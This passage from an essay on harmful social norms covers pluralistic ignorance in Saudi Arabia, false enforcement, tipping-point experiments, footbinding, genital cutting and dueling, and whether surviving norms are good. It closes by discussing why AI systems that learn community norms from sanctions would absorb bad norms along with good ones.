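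In an anonymous survey taken on their phones, 87% of the men agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Each man then guessed how many of the others in his session had agreed, with a $20 prize for the closest guess. The average guess was 63%, and 72% of the men guessed too low.

The researchers showed a randomly chosen half of the men a chart of how the men in their session had actually answered. Every man then chose between a $5 gift card and signing his wife up for a service that would send her job listings. Three to five months later, surveyors phoned the men and reached 381 whose answers they could match to the original survey.

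| Outcome | Men shown no chart | Men shown the chart |
|---|---|---|
| Signed wife up for the job service | 23.5% | 32.0% |
| Wife had since applied for a job outside the home | 5.8% | 16.2% |
| Wife had since interviewed for one | 1.1% | 5.8% |
| Wife worked outside the home | 7.4% | 9.4% |

All these differences were statistically significant except the one for employment. Sign-ups rose from 21% to 34% among men who had not overestimated their session's support, and hardly changed among those who had. This is what we would expect if the chart worked by correcting mistakes, though the difference between the two groups was not statistically significant.

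The sign-up result is the most convincing, because the men gave up money to sign their wives up. The later results depend on what husbands told a surveyor. A man who had learned that other men approved of working wives might have felt freer to admit that his own wife had applied for a job. The interview figures are also based on only 2 wives in one group and 11 in the other.

Bursztyn and colleagues used a national online survey of about 1,500 married men to test whether men were exaggerating their own support, which would make their low guesses about others more accurate. Of those asked directly, 82% said that women should be allowed to work outside the home. Others saw a list of opinions and reported only how many they agreed with, which kept their individual answers hidden. Comparing their totals with those of men whose list left out women's work gave an estimate of 80% support, which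 suggests that hardly any men were hiding opposition. In this national sample, 92% underestimated other men's support, compared with 72% in the Riyadh sessions, perhaps because they were guessing about strangers.

The men seem to have misjudged one another partly because they rarely discussed the subject. In another survey, men who often talked about it with male friends and relatives made only small mistakes about other men's views, while those who rarely did made large ones.

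The researchers also worked with a Saudi survey company that was hiring about 300 women for a day's work. The women could interview people by telephone from home, or in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of those who received no extra information, 18% chose the malls. Among those who first heard that 82% of young married men supported women's right to work outside the home, the share was 15 percentage points higher, and more of them turned up for work.

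Even so, about two-thirds of the men who saw the chart still preferred the gift card. A man can think that women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and some wives may not have wanted a job. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a survey of students at King Saud University in Riyadh, also found that both men and women underestimated support for women working. But the pattern was markedly different for questions about how women's work affects the family. Misjudging other people's opinions therefore partly explains why so few Saudi women worked outside the home, but many families may also have had reservations that learning those opinions would not remove.

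### Where corrections fail

People in other countries make the same mistake. La Ferrara and Yanagizawa-Drott describe data that Bursztyn and his co-authors later collected in 60 countries. In essentially all the developing countries among them, people underestimated support for women's freedom to work outside the home. In Ethiopia, Ghana and Kenya, more than 80% of people supported it, but most thought support was much lower.

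Correcting people's beliefs about what one group thinks can be useful even if they care more about another group's opinion. In Texas, people who learned the average US opinion also changed their estimates of what other Texans and their own co-workers thought. The women hired for the Saudi survey responded to a national figure, although they presumably cared more about what their own relatives would say.

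However, telling people that a cause is popular helps only if they want to match what others do, and sometimes they do the opposite. Before a protest in Hong Kong, researchers asked people whether they planned to go and how many others they expected to attend. They then told some of the participants how many people actually planned to go. Those who learned that turnout would be higher than they had thought became less likely to go themselves. They may have decided that they were no longer needed, or that joining a large crowd was less admirable than joining a small one.

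In Somalia, the effect of a correction also depended on what people could already see. In some communities, organizers announced the result of the secret vote and also asked people to step into a circle if they opposed infibulation. Using both methods reduced cutting only where the announced share of opponents was higher than the share who stepped in. There, the announcement revealed opposition that had not been visible in the circle. Elsewhere, people could already see about as much opposition as the organizers announced, so they had less to learn from the announcement.

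Bringing a whole community together may not be enough either. A program in rural Bangladesh worked with several groups at once to reduce child marriage, but a trial of it in 51 communities found no significant average effect on behavior. The program did more to promote girls' rights than to correct specific misperceptions of other people's opinions, so the result isn't direct evidence against the Saudi approach.

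People who already dislike a norm may need an excuse to break it more than they need information. In Kampala, Uganda, motorcycle taxi drivers privately disliked speeding but felt pressure to do it because other drivers thought it was cool. Researchers paid drivers to obey the speed limit and made the payments public. The drivers could then slow down without losing face, because they could say they were doing it for the money. Anti-dueling oaths for officeholders gave gentlemen a similar excuse to refuse a challenge.

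### Why people enforce a norm they dislike

Some of the drivers who dislike speeding may also mock slow drivers. Obeying an unpopular norm is easier to explain than helping to impose it on others. One explanation is moralistic punishment, in which people who fail to punish are themselves punished. Centola and colleagues propose another that doesn't require anyone to punish bystanders. People who conform only to win approval worry that others will notice. To look like true believers, they criticize people who break the norm. Their criticism frightens other doubters, who then have the same reason to criticize.

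They tested this idea in a simulation of 1,000 people on a grid, each with eight neighbors. Five were true believers, who always followed the norm and pressed others to follow it if they saw too many people breaking it. The other 995 were skeptics, who privately opposed the norm. The strength of a skeptic's opposition, *S*, varied evenly between 0 and 0.38. The pressure on each skeptic was the share of neighbors enforcing the norm minus the share enforcing opposition to it. Skeptics complied if the pressure was greater than *S*, and also enforced the norm if it was greater than *S* + 0.125, where 0.125 is the added burden of enforcement.

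One neighbor out of eight is also 0.125, so a skeptic needs one more enforcing neighbor to enforce the norm than to obey it:

| Neighbors enforcing the norm, minus those enforcing opposition | Skeptics who comply | Skeptics who also enforce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% |
| 2 | 66% | 33% |
| 3 | 99% | 66% |
| 4 | 100% | 99% |

The simulation began with every skeptic openly ignoring the norm. When the researchers scattered the five believers at random, nothing changed, because a skeptic rarely had more than one of them as a neighbor. When they put the believers next to each other, the norm usually took over. A skeptic beside three believers was under a pressure of 0.375, enough to make two-thirds of skeptics enforce the norm. Each new enforcer added to the pressure on skeptics farther away. Once everyone nearby was complying, the believers had no reason to keep enforcing it, and the skeptics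 maintained the norm by pressuring one another.

The five believers could not do this if everyone observed everyone else. Five people in 1,000 exert a pressure of only 0.005, far below the 0.125 that even the most timid skeptic needs before enforcing the norm. In that setting, the norm spread only when believers made up about a third of the population. Universal enforcement is an equilibrium in both settings, because nobody would gain by being the only one to stop, but a small group can bring it about only if people respond to their immediate neighbors.

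Adding believers sometimes weakened the norm. In some conditions, five believers could spread it but 500 could not, because believers surrounded by other believers see so much compliance that they stop enforcing. The norm also collapsed when skeptics who enforced it could become sincere believers, since sincere believers are satisfied once others comply, while pretenders have to keep proving their loyalty. Ties between distant neighborhoods also made the norm harder to spread, which may be one reason news of foreign women with natural feet helped the campaigners against footbinding.

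The simulation shows that false enforcement could sustain an unpopular norm, but it assumes that people enforce norms when they feel pressure to conform. *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* (Willer, Kuwabara and Macy, 2009) looked for this behavior in real people.

### Three cups of wine

In their first experiment, 52 students each tasted three cups of nonalcoholic wine and graded them from A to F. Two of the cups contained the same wine, and the third contained that wine mixed with vinegar. A computer showed each student the grades of five invented tasters, most of whom had supposedly taken a wine course. Four of these tasters gave one of the identical cups an A or B and the other a C or D. The student graded next, and then the last invented taster gave both identical cups an A.

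Of the 51 students with usable data, 27 rated the second of the identical cups below the first, as the majority had. The students then graded one another's skill at tasting wine, including the skill of the dissenter who had been right. The researchers told half of the students that the group would see these grades and the other half that the grades would be anonymous.

Students who had gone along with the majority graded the dissenter below the other tasters in public but above them in private. Students who had not gone along preferred the dissenter in both cases. The private grades suggest that many of the conformers had not been persuaded.

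A second experiment, in which students judged an academic text, found the same pattern. A third found that people who enforce a norm seem more sincere in their support for it, so enforcement works as a disguise. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan, in *Faking It Is Hard to Do*, point out that this argument implies an enforcer can look more sincere than a bystander even though the enforcer is more likely to have broken the norm in private. A norm will also have enforcers as long as the group has insecure members.

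The wine experiment had only 27 conformers, split between its public and private versions, so it provides limited evidence on its own. The researchers had also deliberately tried to make the students anxious about their taste, and giving a stranger a bad grade is a much milder punishment than shunning or attacking a neighbor. But enforcing the norm achieved so little for these students that their wish to look sincere was probably a strong reason for doing it.

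False enforcement, in which people punish dissent to hide their own doubts, makes an unpopular norm harder to end. If people merely overestimate support for the norm, a few honest people may be enough to expose the mistake. Under false enforcement, everyone sees the first honest person get punished. A survey that reveals private opinion might not help either, because someone who knows that most neighbors privately reject the norm can still expect them to join in the punishment. The Saudi men did respond to the survey results, which suggests that they had mainly feared the disapproval of sincere opponents.

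### Bad norms in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely be sure that an everyday norm is bad for everyone who follows it, but in a laboratory they can set the payoffs so that it is. Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues (2017), in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms*, did this by changing a standard cooperation experiment, in which people can put money into a shared fund that benefits the group more than it costs the contributor. They set the payoffs so that contributing made both the contributor and the group poorer.

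Suppose four people have 20 tokens each, and every token contributed to the fund pays each of them 0.2 tokens. A contributed token returns only 0.8 tokens in total, so if everyone contributes everything, each ends up with 16 tokens instead of 20. Keeping all 20 tokens leaves a person 16 better off than contributing them, so he will contribute only if he expects the others to take more than 16 tokens from him as punishment for keeping them.

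In an experiment where contributing harmed the group, Abbink and colleagues found that people contributed more when they could punish one another, which left groups poorer. This supports Boyd and Richerson's argument that punishment can stabilize harmful rules as well as useful ones. But pluralistic ignorance doesn't seem to have been the cause. In a second experiment, most people thought it was socially inappropriate not to contribute, whether or not anyone could punish them. They had probably learned outside the laboratory that decent people contribute, and they applied the same rule in the experiment.

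Smerdon, Offerman and Gneezy (2020), in *"Everybody's doing it"*, directly compared the two explanations for why bad norms persist. A bad norm that is simply an equilibrium of a coordination game should survive even when people know each other's preferences, whereas one that depends on pluralistic ignorance should survive mainly when they don't. The results clearly supported pluralistic ignorance. Bad norms also lasted better when people's payoffs depended more on matching one another.

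This suggests that people who all want to change don't usually stay trapped once they know that the others want to change too. But a participant who changes first in a laboratory loses a little money and can try again in the next round, while a parent who leaves a daughter's feet unbound has no second chance. When changing first is that risky, people may need to see that others have already acted, even if they know what others prefer.

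*Predicting social tipping and norm change in controlled experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) studied groups whose members gradually came to prefer a new option but lost money when they failed to match others. An example with invented payoffs shows how the penalty for not matching can keep such a group on the old norm. Suppose that following the old norm is worth 4 and following the new one is worth 6. People meet in random pairs, and both lose 10 if their choices differ. If a share *q* of the group has switched, the old norm yields 4 − 10*q* on average and the new one yields 6 − 10(1 − *q*). These are equal when *q* is 40%, so a person gains by switching only if more than 40% of the group has already switched. If the penalty is 5, this tipping point falls to 30%. If it is below 2, a person gains by switching even when no one else has.

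A threshold model of this kind correctly predicted in 96% of cases whether a group would abandon the bad norm. Many groups never did. Some of these could choose the penalty for not matching and trapped themselves by setting it too high. Andreoni and colleagues found that most groups switched when their members had help reaching a common understanding that change would benefit them. The people who switched first tended to dislike conforming and to be more willing to take risks, so a group with few such people may stay stuck even if everyone would gain from a change.

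### Why 25% isn't a general rule

Campaigners often hear that a committed minority of 25% can change a norm. The figure comes from *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018). The researchers formed ten online groups of 20 to 30 people. In each round, members were paired, and both suggested a name for a face in a picture. They earned money if their names matched and lost money if they didn't. After each group had settled on a single name, the researchers introduced confederates who insisted on a different one. Most of the others switched when confederates made up about a quarter or more of the group, but the old name survived when there were fewer.

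A quarter was enough partly because people responded to their recent partners rather than to the whole group. Suppose that, in a large group, a share *C* is committed to the new name and everyone else uses whichever name most of their last three partners used. If a share *p* of the group currently uses the new name, the chance that at least two of three partners used it is 3*p*² − 2*p*³. The share using the new name therefore settles where

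*p* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(3*p*² − 2*p*³).

If 10% of the group is committed to the new name, its use rises to about 17% and stops there. If 12% are committed, everyone eventually switches. The tipping point is 11%, but it rises to about 24% if people remember twelve partners instead of three, because a small minority is less likely to dominate a larger sample by chance. If everyone knows what the whole group is doing, committed people have to make up half the group.

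The result also depends on what people stand to lose. In the naming experiment, neither name was better, and no one thought using the wrong one was shameful. In the stag hunt example, where the old practice is safe and the new one is worthless without a partner, more than 75% have to switch. In Centola's earlier simulation, the share of believers needed ranged from five in 1,000 to about a third of the population, depending on who could observe whom.

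The naming experiment also tested people who never gave in, whatever the consequences, but a villager who signs a pledge may abandon it if too few others join. In the marriage-matching game, a campaign that persuaded 25% of families to stop cutting would fall short of the 40% it needed, and those families would be better off if they resumed cutting.

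## Whether norms that survive tend to be good

Bad norms have lasted for generations in very different societies, but for different reasons:

| Norm | What keeps people complying | Who bears the cost | Who gains | Private support | What ended or weakened it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Footbinding | Fears for a daughter's marriage, often mistaken by the end; perhaps her handwork | Girls | Powerful men at first; later perhaps parents who sold the handwork | Poorly recorded, but some parents had doubts | Factory cloth, an enforced ban in Taiwan, probably pledges in the cities |
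| Female genital cutting | Sincere belief, exclusion by other women, marriage in some places | Girls and women | Older women in Senegambia; perhaps some men | Often strong where cutting is common | Information about harm and about other people's views, some bans |
| Dueling | Contempt for men who refused, and the loss of credit or office | Duelists and their families | Perhaps creditors, patrons and victims of libel | Divided | Ridicule, honorable excuses, the ruin of the planter class |
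| Cultures of honor | Upbringing and other men's contempt | Men who fight, and their victims | Owners of herds where law was weak | Substantial, though men overestimate it | A slow decline over generations |
| Privately rejected norms | Mistaken beliefs about other people, and false enforcement | People who would rather act differently | A few sincere believers | Weak | Accurate information about other people's opinions |

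The marriage-matching game, in which every family wants to stop and none can do so alone, doesn't fully describe any of these cases. Most of the Senegambian women who expected their girls to be cut had no settled objection to it, so a promise from their neighbors to stop would have changed little. Most of the Saudi men rejected the norm against working wives but were wrong about what the others thought. Retaliation was once useful because it protected herds. Young (2015) points out in *The Evolution of Social Norms* that several mechanisms often sustain the same norm, which helps explain why researchers still disagree about footbinding.

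What we can infer from a norm's survival depends on why people keep it. If they believe in it, its survival at least reflects their judgment, which may be mistaken. But a norm can also survive without reflecting almost anyone's judgment, because each person wrongly thinks the others believe in it.

### How much survival can show

Survival is evidence that a norm is good only if good norms are more likely to survive than bad ones. Suppose that half of a society's norms are good, and that 5% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones disappear each century. After one century, 51% of the remaining norms are good, and after ten centuries, 63% are. If 80% of the bad norms disappeared each century instead, 83% of the remaining norms would be good after one century. We can therefore infer little about whether a norm is good from its age until we know how quickly bad norms disappear.

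The economist Friedrich Hayek thought competition between groups removed many harmful and inefficient norms. In *Law, Legislation and Liberty* (1973–79) and *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), he argued that people follow many rules whose benefits they can't explain. In his account, groups adopted these rules for various reasons, often by accident. Groups whose rules worked better grew richer and more numerous, and other groups joined or copied them. A surviving rule may therefore reflect more experience than any one critic has, and a critic who sees no use for it may have missed something.

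Some customs support Hayek's argument. Joseph and Natalie Henrich found in 2010 that food taboos in Fijian villages steer pregnant and breastfeeding women away from the fish most likely to carry dangerous toxins. The taboos protect the women even if they don't know about the toxins.

Other customs seem to do harm for just as long. The anthropologist Robert Edgerton collected examples in *Sick Societies* (1992), and the book's review in Kirkus Reviews mentions religious beliefs that make people fearful and food taboos that leave them with poor diets. Edgerton called a custom maladaptive if it caused a population or its culture to die out, made so many members dissatisfied that their society was in danger, or damaged people's health so badly that they couldn't meet their own needs or keep their society going (quoted in Bertonneau, 2009, *Robert Edgerton's 'Sick Societies' (1992) Revisited*).

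These are demanding conditions, and footbinding arguably met none of them for most of its history. China's population grew enormously while mothers were binding their daughters' feet. A society can evidently keep a very harmful norm for centuries without collapsing, which is evidence against the view that competition removes such norms. Kirkus Reviews criticizes Edgerton for circular reasoning about why societies break down. Hayek's followers risk the same mistake in reverse if they infer that a custom must be useful because it has lasted.

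Trial and error can improve the Fijian food taboos one household at a time. If a woman ignores a taboo and falls ill, her neighbors learn something about the fish, whatever they eat themselves. But a family that gave up footbinding alone would not have learned how families fare when many give it up together. Hayek's argument is weakest for norms that are equilibria, because no one can try out the alternative unless many others do too.

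*Does biology constrain culture* (Rogers 1988) uses a model to show that learning from others can spread without leaving anyone better adapted. This weakens a related argument, also described in the paper, that natural selection would have altered or destroyed the capacity for culture if learned customs tended to reduce people's chances of surviving and reproducing, so customs should tend to help. Suppose that working out the best behavior for oneself yields a payoff of 7 after subtracting the effort, while copying takes no effort and yields 10 if the behavior still suits current conditions and 0 if it doesn't. The first copiers do well because they copy people who have recently worked out the best behavior. As copying spreads, people increasingly copy other copiers, whose behavior may be out of date, until copying also yields only 7 on average. People then do only as well on average as they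 would have done without copying. Even if customs did help people reproduce, they wouldn't necessarily be good for the people who follow them.

Hayek didn't claim that surviving traditions must be good, any more than he claimed that cockroaches have moral value because they have survived for a long time.

### Ranchers and other close-knit groups

The legal scholar Robert Ellickson made a narrower claim in *Order without Law* (1991), his study of cattle ranchers and their neighbors in Shasta County, California. According to Reason's *The Irrelevance of Law*, he argues that close-knit groups tend to develop norms that maximize their members' welfare. Ellickson calls a group close-knit if its members share informal power widely and easily learn how others have behaved.

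Ranchers in Shasta County thought that an owner should take responsibility for damage by his cattle, even where the law did not make him liable. Neighbors kept a rough account of favors owed and gossiped about anyone who didn't do his share. The norm was probably efficient, since a rancher can often control his animals more cheaply than all his neighbors can fence them out, and hardly anyone had to hire a lawyer.

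Even these ranchers held on to the costly and mistaken belief that their liability for road accidents depended on whether the county had designated the land as open range. Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review* explains that the designation didn't affect their liability, but when the county closed a range, some ranchers gave up their grazing leases there. Accurate information about the law apparently didn't spread through Shasta County as well as news about neighbors did.

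Ellickson's claim covers only group members' everyday dealings with one another. Nineteenth-century whalers, another of his examples, had workable rules about who owned a harpooned whale but none to stop them from killing too many. Footbinding and genital cutting don't refute him either, because the girls had almost no power. Dueling is a better test, because southern gentlemen knew a great deal about one another and had similar power to shun one another, yet they still risked their lives over insults. Ellickson could reply, as several economists have, that duels protected credit or discouraged libel, but he would then have to explain why northern gentlemen could give up dueling without any obvious loss.

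In *Law, economics, and inefficient norms*, Posner (1996) argues that close-knit groups often have norms that are inefficient even for their own members. Nobody can directly measure all the benefits of a rule, so he describes three indirect tests of efficiency. They are whether rational people might have chosen the rule in circumstances where they could be expected to choose well, whether the rule could outcompete its rivals in an evolutionary process that favors efficient rules, and whether it matches the efficient rule in an economic model.

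Most norms fail the test of choice because nobody chose them. Posner describes norms as emerging from people's more or less spontaneous approval or disapproval of what they see. A legislature can replace a bad law with one vote, but a norm changes only when many people react differently. Posner grants that norms have an advantage over laws, since everyone affected by a norm helps to make it by reacting. But a six-year-old whose mother is binding her feet has hardly any influence on the norm, because she can cry but can't penalize anyone for ignoring her.

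Evolutionary models give mixed results on whether the norms that survive tend to be good. *Social Coordination and Social Change* (1996) models people who need to agree on the same rules and sometimes make mistakes. Over the long run, they settle on rules that are efficient and fairly balanced. However, Mahoney and Sanchirico's *Competing norms and social evolution* (2001) shows that evolution leads away from efficiency in many of the games that legal scholars use to describe property, accidents and contracts. In *Evolutionary stability of social norms in a socio-economic equilibrium model*, a suboptimal norm can also win, although norms are more likely to persist if they make their believers better off.

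The last test is too easy to pass. Dueling fits several economic models that give conflicting explanations of its purpose. At least some of these models must be wrong about what kept gentlemen dueling, and the fit doesn't show which ones.

In *Social Norms and Economic Theory* (1989), the philosopher Jon Elster argued that even if a norm benefits everyone, the benefit doesn't explain the norm unless someone can show how it keeps people following it. He also thought that many norms benefit nobody. For example, people don't offer to buy a stranger's place near the front of a line, although the buyer and the seller would both gain and nobody else would wait longer. A defender of the norm could answer that if such sales were normal, people would join lines just to sell their places. This may be right, but someone could think of it without any evidence, and a clever person could probably find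 a similar defense for almost any custom.

In *The Cement of Society*, published the same year, Elster applied the point to wage bargaining. One union may insist on equal pay for equal work, while another insists on equal pay for everybody. Each believes its own norm is fair, and their self-righteousness can block an agreement that would benefit both.

### Copying successful neighbors

Boyd and Richerson's work on punishment implies that almost any norm can be stable, so it does not explain why so many norms are useful. *Group Beneficial Norms Can Spread Rapidly in a Structured Population* (Boyd and Richerson, 2002) proposes that people copy those who are doing well, including people in neighboring groups. If one group has reached a better equilibrium, its neighbors see the results and start to copy it. Once enough people in a neighboring group have done so, that group passes its own tipping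 point and completes the change on its own.

In the stag hunt example, the old practice is worth 3 to anyone who follows it, and the new one is worth 4*q*, where *q* is the share of the village that has adopted it. Suppose everyone in one village follows the new practice and gets 4, while everyone in the next village follows the old one and gets 3. People compare themselves with others at random, and a share *m* of these comparisons is with someone from the other village. A person who sees that someone else is doing better may copy that person's practice, and is more likely to do so when the difference is bigger.

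In the village that follows the old practice, comparisons with the other village draw people toward the new practice with a strength of *m* × (4 − 3). Comparisons at home draw the first adopters back, because they have few partners and get less than 3. The strength of this pull is (1 − *m*) × *q* × (3 − 4*q*), which is greatest when *q* is 3/8. The new practice takes over only if it can get past this point, which requires

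*m* > 0.5625 × (1 − *m*), or *m* > 0.36.

People would therefore have to make more than 36% of their comparisons with the other village. If the new practice is worth 6*q* instead of 4*q*, the threshold falls to 11%, so a large and obvious improvement can spread with much less contact.

This process is fast because no group has to die out. Collins, in *Boyd and Richerson's group selection*, asks whether it should count as group selection, since a practice would seem to need an individual advantage to spread within the new group. In the example, the practice has that advantage only after three quarters of the village have adopted it. Until then, the neighbors' success has to make up for the first adopters' losses.

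News of foreign women with natural feet may have worked this way in China. But Mandinka families in Senegambia have not copied their Wolof neighbors, so seeing an alternative isn't always enough. Copying successful people can also spread a harmful norm. On Mackie's account, footbinding reached ordinary families because each rank copied the one above it, which was richer and more powerful, but not because it bound its daughters' feet. Santana, Patel and colleagues (2016) argue similarly that cultures usually adopt only some of a more successful culture's traits, and not necessarily for reasons that group selection can explain.

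Even if people don't copy better norms, groups with worse ones may break up or lose wars, but this process is slow. In *Can Group-Functional Behaviors Evolve by Cultural Group Selection*, Soltis, Boyd and Richerson (1995) used records of group extinctions in New Guinea to estimate that a beneficial trait would take at least 500 to 1,000 years to spread this way.

A better norm can take a long time to spread, even when groups without it break up more often. Suppose that one group in a hundred has the better norm and never breaks up, while every other group has a 20% chance of breaking up in each generation. The surviving groups replace those that break up, in proportion to their numbers. The better norm then takes 41 generations, or about a thousand years, to reach 99% of groups. Footbinding lasted about that long. If groups with the better norm instead have a 19% chance of breaking up, compared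 with 20% for the others, the same change takes more than 18,000 years.

Winning groups may also have norms that are bad for their members. A group that teaches its young men to die rather than retreat may take its neighbors' land, and its norms will then spread along with its people.

### When survival is better evidence

A norm's survival is much better evidence that it is good if the people it harms can refuse, complain or vote. Chinese girls often resisted footbinding, but their families usually went ahead anyway, and the damage was done by the time a girl was old enough for her opinion to count. In Senegambia, an older woman who was injured by female genital cutting may even gain authority from the practice.

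People also need to be able to see an alternative. Where nearly all women are cut, couples have little chance to see one. Southern gentlemen, by contrast, could see northern gentlemen living without duels for half a century, and they kept dueling. This is some evidence that dueling suited southern conditions, or at least that seeing an alternative wasn't enough while refusing a duel still meant disgrace.

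If members can easily join another group and most stay, they probably value what their group offers. But a villager who leaves her relatives also loses childcare and help in a crisis, so her staying is little evidence that she likes the village's norms. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that easy exit can also weaken protest, because the people who care most leave first. A norm might then survive because its critics have left.

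Surviving competition between groups is evidence that a norm is good mainly when the norm has large effects that outsiders can see and groups can copy one another peacefully. It is weakest as evidence about harms to people whose suffering hardly affects the group's wealth or strength. Girls with bound feet could still spin and bear children, so a village that practiced footbinding might compete well with one that didn't.

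### Bad by whose standard

An economist might call a norm bad only if everyone affected would now prefer some available alternative. This standard avoids weighing one person's gain against another's loss, and universal cutting in the marriage-matching game counts as bad under it. But one person who prefers the norm is enough to keep it from counting as bad. Cutting in a Gambian village would not count as bad if a single older woman would lose authority when it ended, and neither would a caste system that the highest caste liked. The norm also partly shapes people's present preferences, so a woman who grew up hearing that uncut women are dirty may sincerely want her daughter cut.

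A second possibility is to ask what people would want if they understood the norm's effects and knew what life without it was like. Adama Baldeh, the Gambian father who turned against cutting, already cared about his daughter's health and lacked only the facts. Chinese parents who bound their daughters' feet to make them marriageable were often mistaken in thinking this was necessary, at least toward the end of the practice, so their own aims gave them a reason to stop.

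Information doesn't always change people's minds, though. Most of the Senegambian women who called cutting an important tradition also knew that it was very painful. It is hard to say what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts, and a critic may be tempted to assume that anyone who still disagrees must be missing one.

Neither standard deals well with children, because the preferences in question are mostly their parents'. Judging a norm by the child's interests avoids this problem, but those interests depend on what other families do. If everyone shuns uncut women, a mother may be right that her daughter would suffer more from being the only girl left uncut than from being cut. The mother may then deserve little blame, but the norm is still bad for the girl, who would be better off if nobody were cut. Judging a norm therefore requires comparing it with other patterns of behavior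 across all families, even though a parent's choice has to be judged given what other families already do.

*Evaluating Bad Norms* (Thrasher 2018) rejects several familiar standards and proposes a "comparative-functional analysis" to sort better norms from worse ones without simply applying the critic's own morality. One way to make such a comparison is to ask what a norm does for people and whether something else could do it with less harm. In parts of Kenya, for example, organizers have since the 1990s offered alternative rites of passage that keep the teaching, gifts and celebration but leave out genital cutting. If girls who go through these rites win the same respect as women who were cut, the alternative serves the same function with far less harm. If their neighbors still treat them as children, campaigners know that the new rite doesn't yet confer adult status.

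### The relativist objection

In 1947 the executive board of the American Anthropological Association told the United Nations that standards and values are relative to the culture they come from. On this view, an outsider who calls a custom harmful is only reporting that it breaks her own culture's rules. Colonial history gives this view some force. The missions in Kenya that demanded an end to female genital cutting belonged to a society that was taking Kikuyu land, and they were sure they knew what was good for Kikuyu girls.

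Some women who have been cut also reject outsiders' account of the practice. The anthropologist Fuambai Ahmadu, who grew up partly in the United States, chose as an adult to be cut in Sierra Leone and has argued that Western campaigners exaggerate the harm and ignore what initiation means to the women who take part. Her experience can't represent that of a child or of a woman with infibulation, but it shows that informed adults can disagree about the practice.

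The objection is weaker where a critic can appeal to values or aims that participants already have. Most of the men surveyed in Riyadh already disagreed with the Saudi norm against working wives. Hamilton believed that dueling was wrong, his church condemned it, and his state's laws prohibited it. Footbinding no longer served its supporters' own aims once it stopped helping girls to marry.

Milder cutting in Somalia is different, because most people in the pilot for the ballot sincerely supported it. Better information about complications might change many minds, but no one knows how many. Southern men who approve of fighting over an insult may also know the risks and think that a man who walks away has lost something worth more than safety. They overestimate one another's aggressiveness, but some would presumably still approve of fighting after learning the truth.

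A critic of these norms has to rely on a principle that some participants reject, such as that nobody should permanently injure a healthy child for the sake of custom. Relativism doesn't rule this out, because if all standards are local, so is the standard that outsiders should leave other cultures alone. A careful relativist can accept this and say only that people who reject the critic's principle haven't made an error of fact or logic. The critic can agree and still hold the principle, but she then has to apply it to her own society too. The anthropologist Richard Shweder and others have asked why countries that ban even a ritual nick on a girl's genitals allow parents to have a healthy boy circumcised. Someone who condemns cutting girls because it harms them needs an answer based on the harm to the child, not on which custom is more familiar.

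## What a norm-tracking AI would do to a bad norm

People who disagree about circumcision, or about whether a man should fight over an insult, still share streets, markets and courts, partly by following common rules that few of them would have chosen. Some researchers want AI systems to fit into society in the same way, by learning and following the rules of the community they work in. A norm-tracking AI infers a community's norms from its members' behavior and sanctions and then acts on them, so it would learn the bad norms along with the good ones.

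### The case for following local norms

AI safety researchers usually aim for alignment, which means getting a system to pursue the goals or values people want it to. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, object that this work too often assumes people share some hidden set of values. They criticize Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. They think it treats deep moral disagreement as a misunderstanding that more thought would clear up. They expect many disagreements to last, and they think societies hold together because norms, laws and courts keep those disagreements from escalating.

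Leibo and colleagues' central concept is appropriateness, the sense of what behavior suits a particular place and role. A chatbot built for a comedy club, for example, shouldn't talk like one built for a kindergarten. Among strangers, norms determine what is appropriate, and Leibo and colleagues define norms by sanctions. A behavior is normative if a widespread, conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it or discourages the opposite. Bicchieri's definition also requires people to hold certain beliefs about what others do and expect. The definition based on sanctions is easier for a machine to apply, because it can observe praise and criticism but has to infer beliefs.

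Leibo and colleagues propose that communities and app developers take a common AI model and adapt it to their own standards. Each system would keep learning from its users' complaints, abandoned conversations and records of what got people banned, and from watching members sanction one another. They recommend precautions because in 2016 a group of users deliberately taught the chatbot Tay to use offensive language. A system should check whether its users are credible guides to the norm, and it could learn a new norm well before acting on it.

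These precautions are meant to stop a system from learning the wrong norm, but they don't help when it correctly learns a bad one. Leibo and colleagues say that what is appropriate isn't always good. They point out that people once considered slavery appropriate, and that norms about what is polite to discuss can hide how unpopular an authoritarian regime is. They also cite evidence that women volunteer for unrewarding tasks at work, and are asked to do them, more often than men.

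Norms can change in several ways. People acting together can change how strangers treat each other, which one person can't do alone. A legislature can change a law quickly, and people who at first obey it only when someone is watching may later follow it in private. Norms also change as younger generations replace older ones. A norm can collapse suddenly once hidden opposition starts to show, as in Kuran's account of the Soviet bloc.

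Leibo and several of the same colleagues answer the charge of relativism in a 2025 paper, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*. The title comes from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who compared moral progress to sewing a large quilt. They argue that although norms differ from place to place, researchers can still study rigorously how people learn norms, adapt them and resolve conflicts. Their approach focuses on keeping conflicts from escalating until they tear a society apart.

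Footbinding would do well by that standard, because the many girls who resisted it were in no position to start a conflict that threatened anyone. Leibo and colleagues hope that norms will help societies adapt and innovate as well as keep the peace, so they have grounds to object to a custom that cripples children. But a system that learns from sanctions would observe mothers criticizing one another for leaving a daughter's feet unbound, and that criticism would contain no information about what the custom does to the girls.

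They also expect competition to help. If each community runs its own AI, people can leave communities whose norms they dislike, and a community that tolerates harmful discrimination will struggle to attract members. They acknowledge that people with close ties to a community may find it too hard to leave. A six-year-old girl can't leave at all, and she probably wouldn't be one of the users whose reactions train the system.

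### Rules that people enforce and rules that matter

Learning that people enforce a rule is easier than learning whether the rule is worth having. *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates this with the Awá, a hunter-gatherer people in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. In one season they took 402 arrows on nine hunting trips and used nine of them. They smoke every part of an arrow over a fire, including the feathers, and they use only dark feathers. One man makes much longer arrows with bright feathers. The others mock him, and he is the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

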